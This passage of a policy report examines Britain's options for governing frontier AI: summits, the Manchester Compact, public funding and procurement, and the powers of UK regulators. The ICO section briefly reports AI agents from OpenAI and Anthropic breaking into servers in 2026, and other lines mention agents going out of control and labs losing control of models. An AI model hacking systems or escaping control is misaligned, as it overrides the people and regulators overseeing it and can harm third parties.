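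Britain signed again in New Delhi, as did the United States, but by then the subject had moved from safety towards jobs, development and access to the technology. The four meetings are not encouraging for a G20 agreement, because the most demanding text was the one that governments did not have to sign.

### The scientific report and the network of institutes

Governments at the Bletchley summit asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) nominated advisers, and AISI provides the secretariat. People often compare the report to the work of the UN's climate panel, but governments approve that panel's summaries line by line,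 while Bengio and his fellow writers decide what goes into theirs. This makes the report quicker to produce and harder to water down, but easier for a government to ignore. The United States reportedly declined to back the 2026 edition.

The report provides the shared evidence base that was promised. It makes no policy recommendations, and its effect on policy is hard to trace, though Peter Kyle relied on it when he set AISI's priorities in 2025.

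Governments agreed at Seoul to form the network of national AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model, and found that small differences in method, such as how a question is translated, can change the result. This matters because no country will accept another's test results until the two agree on how to run the test. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and Britain became its coordinator.

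### Agreements with the United States and India

Britain has two main AI agreements with the United States. The first, from April 2024, committed the two countries' testing institutes to work together, and later that year they jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. The second is the Technology Prosperity Deal, which Starmer and Trump signed in September 2025. It covers AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear power, and its AI provisions focus more on research, investment and adoption than on restraint.

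The deal is a memorandum of understanding, which is a statement of intentions with no legal force. The US government suspended it in December 2025, reportedly out of frustration over British food standards and the tax on digital services. It is not clear that the two governments have fully restored it. OpenAI has also withdrawn from the data centre project with Nscale that it announced in the same week as the deal. The suspension suggests that the US government will use technology cooperation to win concessions on unrelated trade issues. The September 2026 dispute over AISI's access showed that safety testing can be vulnerable too.

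The partnership with India is smaller and steadier. It operates under the 2024 Technology Security Initiative, which the two countries' national security advisers oversee. According to the Cabinet Office, the four trials Narayan announced on his December visit came from a competition to match British AI tools with Indian firms. Only one has much to do with safety. In that trial, the British company Disseqt AI will work with the Indian payments firm CRED on ways to stress-test and monitor AI agents. The others are about cutting costs, finding lost revenue and connecting company systems. None of this affects how a frontier developer trains a model. But India is influential among developing countries, and Britain will need its support in the G20.

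### The Manchester Compact

Burnham first presented the G20 presidency as a chance to broker a global AI agreement in September 2026, with Britain as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He argued that governments should take the biggest decisions about AI and not leave them to technology companies, as Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported the next day. On 30 November he gave the plan a name and some content. The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails for the compact:

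- control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- transparency: developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent verification: outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- public benefit: AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, where Britain takes over the presidency. Negotiations would then run until the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. The Straits Times reported that Burnham accepts the world cannot wait until then to act. The first task is to win agreement on technical standards, according to a Politico analysis summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek news report.

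The legal form of the compact is still open. The government has not said that it wants a treaty, although the Associated Press wrote that leaders would "ratify" an agreement in Manchester, and ratification is a step for treaties. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate before the president could ratify it. A political declaration is much more likely. G20 leaders already made one on AI in 2019, when they endorsed principles that included transparency and accountability. The compact will have to be more precise than those principles to make a difference, so AISI's standards matter more than the four guardrails.

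Politico draws a comparison with Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who brought its members together on financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Their London summit created the Financial Stability Board, which has no power to compel anyone. It agrees standards, its members put them into national law, and they review one another's progress. The same design could work for AI. However, the G20's members were already in a costly financial crisis when Brown brought them together, and the American president wanted an agreement.

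The fourth guardrail is the most likely to divide the G20. In the exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister said developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors". This is sensible for a model that can attack hospitals. But Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and a country with no frontier developer of its own might see the principle as a way for rich countries to keep the best systems for themselves. Britain would have to say who decides which actors are good.

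### The King's meetings

King Charles has held two gatherings of AI leaders. At the first, at Dumfries House in September, he urged them to keep AI under control and beneficial to people and the planet, according to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026). Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the second, at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that arranges private discussions among American and European leaders, published ten principles there, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

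The principles call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design", for humans to stay in control, and for benefits and burdens to be shared fairly. They describe caution at the frontier as common sense. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. They are a weaker set of promises than the one from Seoul. The companies helped to write them, which explains why the companies could agree and why the text contains no deadline, threshold or test.

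The meetings are more useful as diplomacy. Chief executives who might decline a minister's invitation will come to a palace, and the government used the Dumfries House gathering in its efforts to keep AISI's access to models. Burnham also attended the December reception, four days after he called for the compact. But the King acts on ministers' advice and cannot bargain, so companies still have to settle any concessions with the government.

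### Washington's objection

In a September post quoted by the Associated Press (2026), Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". If he meant it literally, the compact has no chance of American support while he is in office. But he may have been objecting mainly to limits that others would impose on him. If so, he might accept standards that American companies and officials helped write.

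The government has at most a partial answer, which is to start with technical standards and rely on the companies' own worries. Burnham told MPs that some people in the laboratories had said intervention was needed, and he was careful to describe his principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", borrowing the president's word. There is some evidence for his claim about the laboratories. In November Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK. But Amodei's support for regulation doesn't commit Anthropic's competitors or the president to it.

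G20 leaders decide by consensus, but when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the other leaders adopted a declaration anyway. Britain could do something similar with what an Enikos headline calls a "coalition of the willing". Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommends that Britain help other middle powers to cooperate, since they increasingly see the need for it. Such a group could agree on common tests and share what it learns about incidents, but it could not inspect laboratories in the United States.

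Britain's own position is a further weakness. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation at home, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December. That avoids creating British rules that conflict with other countries' rules, but it also means Britain will be asking those countries to accept independent checks on developers that its own law does not require.

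### How would anyone check?

An AI agreement would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. Inspectors can see a data centre and measure its electricity use, but from outside the building a dangerous training run looks much like a harmless one. Incident reports depend on the company's honesty. The control guardrail is even harder to check, because the safety methods have the weaknesses AISI described in its letter, and a company could follow every agreed procedure and still lose control of its model.

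Tests before release would also miss the danger that worries Burnham most, which is companies using AI to build better AI. That work happens inside the company, perhaps months before there is a product to examine. On the day of his appearance, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Technical primer* on the process, which covers the evidence governments would need to track it. AISI accepts that faster progress could make it impossible to measure what models can do quickly enough to keep up. This is presumably why Burnham suggested that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", an idea that does not appear in his office's written list.

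Embedding experts would solve part of the problem, but somebody has to choose them and decide what they may publish, which is already disputed in the case of METR's report on Anthropic. The US government could also use export controls to keep British officials out of American laboratories.

A more realistic arrangement would follow aviation, where each country's authority certifies its own manufacturers to a common standard and other countries normally accept the certificate. For AI, the American institute would check American companies, and Britain would rely on the results. AISI's standards could make that possible, provided that the American institute, which has a much smaller budget than AISI, got the money and political backing it needed. China would have to check its own companies too, and neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to trust the other's results. Outsiders can at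 least test the Chinese models that anyone can download, but not those that companies keep private.

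## What can the government do with money, computing power and purchasing?

Public money can help a small British AI company grow, and a quick grid connection can determine where a large American company builds its next data centre. But neither gives the government much influence over how frontier developers train or test their models. Britain spends too little to matter much to those companies as a customer or investor, and electricity, which they want most from Britain, is in short supply.

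The government can use money to influence frontier AI by attaching conditions to it. As a funder, it can require researchers to publish their results. As an investor, it can bargain for a seat on the board, and as a customer, it can refuse to pay for a product that fails a test. A company can avoid these conditions by not taking the money. The Procurement Act 2023 also limits what public bodies can ask for, because the criteria they use to choose a supplier must relate to the subject of the contract. For example, a hospital buying a chatbot can ask for evidence that the chatbot is safe, but it cannot favour a bidder for slowing down work on its next model.

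### Fifty recommendations

Most current programmes grew out of the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, in which Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations. The recommendations cover the foundations of AI (computers, data and skills), its use by public services and businesses, and support for British companies. Clifford called government purchasing power "a huge lever" for shaping new markets in AI, but warned that using it well would require radical change in procurement. In June 2025 DSIT received £2 billion to carry out the plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

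| Recommendation | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a long-term plan for computing within six months | The government published its Compute Roadmap in July 2025 |
| Expand public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030 | Under way; a large new computer opened in Bristol in 2025 |
| Create AI Growth Zones | Five zones named by January 2026, but a leading project has stalled |
| Create a unit to back British AI companies | Sovereign AI has a £500 million fund and has begun investing |
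| Become a better customer for AI | A dedicated procurement scheme made its first two awards in December 2026 |

In its January 2026 progress report, DSIT credited the five zones with "unlocking billions of pounds of private investment". Most of that money had been promised but not yet spent, and companies could still withdraw it.

### The state's own computers

The AI Research Resource is a group of public supercomputers that researchers and start-ups can use for free. Whoever allocates time on them has some influence over what gets built. Clifford wanted directors who could give large amounts of computing power to a few projects of national importance, because spreading it thinly would achieve little. He expected that a twentyfold expansion would let users train several AI models a year.

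Models trained on public computers would not be frontier models. Isambard-AI, the public machine in Bristol, has about 5,400 specialised chips. A single private data centre planned for Loughton in Essex was to have 23,040 chips of a newer type, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). Public computers are therefore most useful to academics and young companies that could not afford to rent the same capacity.

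The government has also been an unreliable provider. In August 2024 Labour cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects less than a year after the Conservatives announced them, as City AM's *UK Government doles out £32m for AI projects* reported. The cancelled projects included an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. DSIT blamed unfunded commitments for the cancellations. Ministers revived the Edinburgh machine in 2025 with up to £750 million, but scientists deciding whether to move to Britain might reasonably wait until it is running.

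### Land and electricity

In an AI Growth Zone, the government helps companies get planning permission and power for data centres faster. Local councils normally decide planning applications, but in October 2025 ministers moved towards letting large data centres use the system for nationally significant infrastructure, under which a secretary of state decides (UK Parliament's *National Infrastructure Planning* (2025)).

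Power is the harder problem, because new data centres have to join a long queue for a grid connection. The government proposed to deal with speculative projects in the queue and reserve the freed capacity for the zones, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Delivering AI Growth Zones*. The UK government's own *Delivering AI Growth Zones* estimates that the measures would bring power up to five years sooner and save a 500-megawatt data centre up to £80 million a year. Such a site would use about 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year at full power, so the saving is up to about £18 per megawatt-hour. That would help, but it is far too little to bring British industrial electricity prices down to American levels.

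#### Stargate UK

The best-known Growth Zone project was Stargate UK, which OpenAI announced in September 2025 with Nscale and the chip designer Nvidia. OpenAI said it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. The partners named only one site, Cobalt Park, near Newcastle. When OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, there was no planning application for new data centre capacity there, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

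OpenAI said it would go ahead with Stargate UK "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Its complaint about regulation mainly concerned copyright. The government had planned to exempt AI training from copyright, then retreated in March after protests from musicians and other artists. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that blaming regulation was "laughable" because companies faced similar copyright issues elsewhere in Europe, though he thought energy costs might well have mattered. Bill McCluggage, a former senior government technology official, suspected that OpenAI was also limiting its risks before a stock market listing and putting pressure on ministers. His explanation seems plausible, since OpenAI had only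 promised to "explore" the project and gave up little by pausing it.

An MP asked what the government would do to prevent more withdrawals. Narayan replied on 28 April that "decisions on investment are a matter for private companies" and that the government was still working with OpenAI to strengthen British computing capacity (Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026)). He did not mention any penalty for OpenAI or any new measure to keep other investors.

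#### Loughton and the Data Centre Covenant

Nscale then lost Microsoft, the main customer for its data centre at Loughton, which is outside the Growth Zones. The investment minister, Lord Stockwood, had written to the local council urging it to approve the £2 billion project, and planning officers cited his letter when they approved it in mid-2026. Microsoft pulled out a few months later. It gave no public reason, but the local network operator had reportedly warned that there might not be enough power until the early to mid-2030s, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026).

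The government responded on 28 October with the Data Centre Covenant. To qualify for extra help, a data centre must pay a fair share of energy costs, invest in its local community, meet high environmental standards, create jobs, favour British suppliers and strengthen national security. If ministers also judge it "strategic", a term they have yet to define, a group chaired by the AI minister will help it move towards the front of the queue for power. The government thinks Britain will need 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, about three times the current capacity of all its data centres.

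The covenant is probably the government's best chance to set conditions for the largest companies, because they cannot buy a faster connection. Its security test already includes sharing information with the government and the NCSC. But the five tests cover the data centre and the company running it, not the models it hosts. Ministers could add a requirement that AISI test any frontier model that runs there, but a developer that objected could still serve British customers from a data centre abroad.

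### Stakes in British companies

Sovereign AI, chaired by the venture capitalist James Wise, invests public money in young British companies in return for shares. It also offers companies computing power and other support. Its first investment was in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, according to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*. It has since backed Ineffable Intelligence, which a former DeepMind researcher founded to develop new AI models, and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs. In November, Sovereign AI and the government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund invested in Agon, a defence company that makes autonomous systems.

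Isomorphic Labs is a strange choice for a fund meant to reduce dependence on foreign companies, since it belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. The investment may still keep skilled jobs in London, but it will not give Britain control of the company.

A shareholder can vote and ask questions, and an early investor can sometimes negotiate a veto over major decisions. These rights could matter if one of the companies reached the frontier. For now, the fund's main purpose is to help companies grow without leaving the UK. About a third of British AI start-ups in one survey were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad, according to ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services*. The National Security and Investment Act already lets ministers block a hostile takeover without owning shares.

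### The government as first customer

Start-ups often struggle to win public contracts because they have little money in reserve and no record of large sales. In August 2026 the government launched a scheme for companies with a working prototype but no major customer. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes the terms. A public body sets a problem, and companies compete to solve it. The winners develop their technology and test it in real conditions, with some payment in advance where appropriate. They keep the intellectual property, so they can sell the product to others.

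The first four competitions were about running health services, making AI computing more efficient, connecting data and AI models across defence, and managing the risks of AI agents. The Budget then added £80 million, bringing the scheme to £180 million.

On 2 December Narayan announced the first two winners, Arondite and Doubleword. Arondite's £3.1 million contract is for the defence work with Taskforce RAID. Doubleword, founded by researchers from University College London and Oxford, will receive £2 million over 18 months to give the government access to leading open models on computers in Britain. It aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output, and had already tripled efficiency on Isambard-AI, according to the Cabinet Office. The two contracts make up less than 3 per cent of the scheme's money. The next round was due to open on 7 December.

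Both projects should make it easier for the government to change suppliers. Arondite's system will let the armed forces replace one AI model with another, and a foreign government can't switch off an open model already running in Britain. This improves the government's bargaining position with the frontier companies, but only for tasks that an open model can do well enough.

The government has also promised up to £100 million to be the first customer for British AI chips. Under this "advance market commitment", it would commit to buying a product before the company had finished it, as long as the final version met an agreed standard. The funding was still subject to checks when ministers announced it in November 2025, according to techUK's *New package puts AI at the heart of national renewal package*.

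### Memoranda with the laboratories

The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. Anthropic agreed to explore how its Claude models could improve public services and to share its research on how people use AI at work. OpenAI agreed to explore investing in British data centres and to share more technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its research tools and planned an automated laboratory in Britain. In return, the government offered to help find uses for the companies' technology and to work with them on research and infrastructure.

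None of this is legally binding, so the government cannot sue a company for failing to invest, or be sued for failing to buy the company's product. When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, it continued the work most likely to bring it customers and staff. It said it was still "delivering on the commitments" in its memorandum to bring frontier AI into public services (ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*), and it was expanding its London research office.

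The government's main project with Anthropic has a similar imbalance. In 2025 DSIT asked for a frontier developer to build an AI assistant for GOV.UK and run a 12-month pilot without payment. techUK's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025) describes the offer as a chance to set the pattern for public services used by more than 15 million people. Anthropic got the work in January 2026. The free pilot saves public money, but DSIT will find it harder to change supplier once it has built a service around one company's model.

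The memoranda are more useful for giving officials regular contact with the companies and supporting AISI's work with them.

### What the £500 million covers

In November, the Prime Minister's Office announced £500 million of Budget money for AI testing, cyber defences and public services, but gave no breakdown. The items below come from techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), which summarises the whole AI package, with details from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

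| Part of the package | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Detecting biological threats and developing treatments |
| AISI | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Finding weaknesses in important computer systems |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents for cyber defence |
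| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | £80m | Early contracts for British companies |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | Investments, especially in robotics and industrial AI |
| AI Pathfinder Fund | £60m | AI for local growth |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | Work with mayors, councils and businesses |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m | Research on jobs and growth |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m–£20m | Chip design skills |
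| AI Challenge Prize | £15m | Rewards for useful AI, starting with health |

This adds up to slightly more than £700 million, of which the first four items make up £415 million. The Budget also had £154 million for cyber defences and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The security items come to £479 million if the £154 million already includes the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, and £609 million if it does not.

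Without the biosecurity money, the total is at most £444 million, so the £500 million probably includes biosecurity, although the Prime Minister's Office did not mention it. The most useful parts for overseeing frontier developers are AISI's £120 million, which adds to its £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review, and perhaps the new unit for AI agents. Most of the rest is for protecting Britain from the effects of AI or helping British companies use and sell it.

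The companies are also subsidising the government. A new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits could greatly help the lab's research, and they probably cost the companies less than their face value. But they make a national security project depend on two of the developers that AISI is meant to examine.

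### Nine days of Alphabet's spending

Alphabet reported about $91 billion (£67 billion) of capital spending for 2025, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them, and told investors to expect roughly twice as much in 2026.

A generous estimate of Britain's yearly public spending on AI, excluding defence, is £1.6 billion, an amount Alphabet spent in about nine days. The estimate includes a quarter of the £2 billion for the Action Plan, a quarter of the £1.6 billion that UK Research and Innovation has committed to AI over four years, and the whole £700 million Budget package, counted in a single year. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* gives the UK Research and Innovation figure. Some of the total may be double counted.

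Britain therefore cannot influence frontier developers by outspending them or by threatening to withhold money they would hardly miss. A few million pounds can make a difference to a company of Doubleword's size, but such companies are not training the models that worry AISI. Public money has more effect on the frontier when it pays for work the companies have less reason to do themselves, such as independent testing. AISI can find ways round a model's safeguards without hundreds of thousands of chips. It does need expert staff, and £120 million can pay for many of them.

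## What can the digital regulators require of AI companies?

Four regulators can demand information from AI companies, order them to change a product and fine them, but only in connection with personal data (the ICO), online content (Ofcom), commercial dealings (the CMA) or finance (the Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA). The FCA supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms. None of the four can hold back a model because it is good at hacking or because its developer may lose control of it.

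| Regulator | Main statutes | Highest fine | Case | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | UK GDPR; Data Protection Act 2018 | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Review of leading model developers | Ten made or promised changes |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Grok on X | No finding yet; X tightened its age checks |
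| CMA | Enterprise Act 2002; Competition Act 1998; Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Usually 10% of worldwide turnover | Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | Closed without a merger investigation |
| FCA | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | No upper limit | Citigroup's trading software (ordinary automation, not AI) | £27.8 million fine |

### The ICO and personal data

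Data protection law applies whenever an organisation collects, stores or uses information about identifiable people. Frontier developers do this on a huge scale, because the text they gather for training contains names, opinions and medical histories. A developer must have a lawful reason for using this information, tell people what it is doing, and let them see their data or object to its use. Stricter conditions apply to information about sensitive subjects such as health and religion.

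Other rules cover decisions that software makes alone, such as rejecting a loan application. In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted a near-ban on such decisions and now allows them subject to safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. A company cannot avoid the rules by having an employee approve the software's decisions without any real chance to change them. The ICO must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, as Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

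The ICO can demand documents, inspect a company's systems and order it to stop using data. Its newest powers let it require technical reports and compel witnesses to attend interviews, according to the ICO (2026). Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) puts the maximum fine at £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

A company does not need a British office to come under these rules. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that had built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, £7.55 million. A tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction, but *Data Privacy Newsletter November 2025* (2025) reports that the Upper Tribunal sided with the ICO in 2025. This was more than three years after the fine, so a foreign company that contests the ICO's jurisdiction may be able to hold out for years.

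The ICO has preferred to negotiate with the frontier developers. In 2024 Meta paused a plan to train AI on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the ICO raised concerns. It later went ahead, with an easier way for users to object. In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), the ICO also claims credit for changes at Microsoft and LinkedIn.

In 2025 the ICO began a wider review of 11 developers. It chose them for their likelihood of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, 2026). Some privacy notices said only that training data "may incidentally include personal data", and some developers had little evidence that they needed all the data they used, according to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers*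 (2026). By October 2026 ten of the developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's DeepSeek, had made changes or promised to. The ICO had paused its review of the eleventh, Elon Musk's xAI, and opened a formal investigation into its Grok chatbot, which was still under way.

The ICO accepts that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with the law, and it has raised the problem with ministers. A strict regulator might have ordered the developers to stop training until they could comply. Negotiation produced results more quickly than the Clearview case did, but some of them are still promises that the ICO will have to check.

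The review also raised the possibility that a model itself contains personal data. According to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*, the ICO thinks a model may do so if someone could extract a person's details from it or use it to single that person out, but would decide case by case. If the ICO did find personal data in a model, it could in principle order the developer to stop using the model, not just to rewrite a privacy notice.

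The ICO was cautious about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer of 2026. In early August it said it was "monitoring developments closely" but had announced no formal investigation, LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents* reported. By October, the ICO said, it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI what risk assessments and safeguards had been in place for recent tests and uses of agents, and its enquiries were continuing. These enquiries can lead to enforcement only if personal data was at risk, so the ICO has little to enforce if an agent breaks into a server and takes only software.

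### Ofcom and chatbots

The Online Safety Act covers search engines, sites that publish pornography, and services where users share content with one another. Providers must assess the risk of illegal content, take reasonable steps to keep it away from users, and remove it quickly once they know about it. They must also protect children from pornography and other harmful material.

The Act treats AI-generated content that a user posts on social media in the same way as a photograph they post. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography. Adding web search could therefore bring a chatbot under the Act, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

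Ofcom can demand information from a company, and senior managers can be prosecuted if they fail to ensure the company provides it. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order the company to make changes and fine it. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a service, or to make internet providers block it, as Mann (2026) explained in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*.

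The Grok case began on 12 January 2026, after people used the chatbot's account on X to create sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom wanted to know whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, and whether it had removed illegal images quickly enough. According to Ofcom, it had finished gathering evidence by October but had not reached even a provisional decision. The investigation had already led X to fix a fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age.

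Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. Yet xAI restricted that app too after talking to Ofcom, first blocking images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing, and later pornographic images for British users. Public anger over the images probably helped. A company under less pressure could have refused, which is a good reason to use the new power over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act.

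Ofcom has moved faster against smaller companies. In November 2025 it fined a company £50,000 for not having proper age checks on its "nudification" site, which used AI to undress people in photographs.

### The CMA, mergers and market power

Under the Enterprise Act, the CMA can investigate a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, even without a majority of the shares. It can block or undo the deal if competition would suffer. This power is relevant to frontier AI because large technology companies have provided much of the laboratories' money, but the CMA allowed all five of the AI partnerships and similar deals it examined in 2024 and 2025.

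The CMA's best-known review of an AI partnership was of Microsoft's with OpenAI. After more than a year, it concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate. The CMA did not pursue Amazon's investment in Anthropic because Anthropic's British business was too small to meet the legal tests. Anthropic has grown so much since then that a similar deal might qualify today. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller laboratory, the CMA decided that this counted as a merger but cleared it.

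The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act lets the CMA designate a very large company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and then set rules for its conduct there. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search. The designation covers the AI summaries in search results but not Google's Gemini assistant. In June 2026 Britain ordered Google to credit sources better in AI search and let publishers opt out, according to a headline in NewsNow's *Competition and Markets Authority news*. A designated company that breaks its rules can be fined 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

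Under the Competition Act, the CMA can also act against any dominant company that abuses its position. On 30 October 2026 it opened a case about Meta's terms for businesses, which might let Meta collect material from publishers' websites for its AI features. Meta had already put its planned new terms on hold, and the CMA had made no finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK CMA Opens Investigation Into Meta's Commercial Terms* (2026).

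Consumer law may prove more useful than competition law for dealing with AI agents. In a conference speech, *Consumer protection under the DMCCA*, Cochrane (2026) said that since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide whether a company has broken consumer law without going to court. The CMA can search premises without warning, order refunds and require changes to a website. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Moving At Pace*.

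According to *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* (Black, 2026), the CMA told businesses in March 2026 that they are as responsible for their AI agents' actions as for those of their staff. On 24 November, the day Meta launched its personal AI agent Muse in Britain, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law applied to it but did not accuse Meta of breaking the law.

These powers are recent, and actual fines have been far below the maximum. A company with a turnover of £30 billion could be fined £3 billion. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA imposed a little over £11.8 million in consumer fines across all industries in the six months to October 2026.

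### The FCA and AI in finance

Carrying on regulated financial business in Britain without permission is a crime. Firms that have permission must follow the FCA's rules whatever technology they use. Under the Consumer Duty, for instance, a bank must try to achieve good outcomes for its retail customers, so it could breach the duty if its chatbot steered them towards unsuitable loans. The FCA can demand documents, interview staff, order an independent review at the firm's expense and restrict the firm's business. It also helps firms try out AI in a supervised scheme.

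The FCA's most relevant large fine so far concerns ordinary automation. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but its software sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million in 2024 for weak controls. It would presumably treat a trading system built on a frontier model in the same way, fining the bank rather than the model's developer.

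Senior bank managers are also individually responsible. Each has a written list of responsibilities, and if the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer of TSB £81,620. He had not made sure that the bank managed its main supplier properly during a move to a new computer system, which went badly wrong. A manager who buys an AI system without checking what its developer promises could face a similar penalty. This gives banks a reason to question developers closely, though small banks may not get many answers.

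The regulators can deal with some suppliers directly. In July 2026 the Treasury designated its first four critical third parties: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. It added five more in November, including Bloomberg and BlackRock (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI laboratory. The Commons Treasury Committee thinks ministers may need to designate particular AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

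Designated suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, as the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) explains. The FCA and the Bank can gather information, assess a supplier's resilience and make rules for it, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. They cannot fine a supplier, but as a last resort they can stop it from serving financial firms. If a frontier developer were designated, the regulators could ask what would happen to banks if its model stopped working, but not whether the model would help somebody make a weapon.

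### When the law reaches the developer

Most of these powers depend on a company's relationship with other people, such as a website's users, a shop's customers or a bank's clients. A model still in the laboratory has no users or customers, so most of the rules do not apply to it yet.

Data protection is the main exception, because training on personal data is a use of that data. The CMA's merger powers also apply directly to developers, but they concern who influences the company and how that affects competition. Google makes frontier models, but the CMA's rules for it cover only its conduct in the designated markets.

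Many developers also sell their own products to the public. OpenAI has to follow consumer law when it sells ChatGPT subscriptions, and so does Meta when it offers Muse. Either company might have to change its model to comply. A developer that supplies only other businesses avoids most of these duties.

The Online Safety Act comes closest to requiring a safety check before release. The provider of a regulated service must update its risk assessment before making a significant change, which could include adding an image generator. But the provider does not need Ofcom's approval for the change, and the assessment covers illegal content and harm to children, not dangerous capabilities in general.

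### A shopping agent goes wrong

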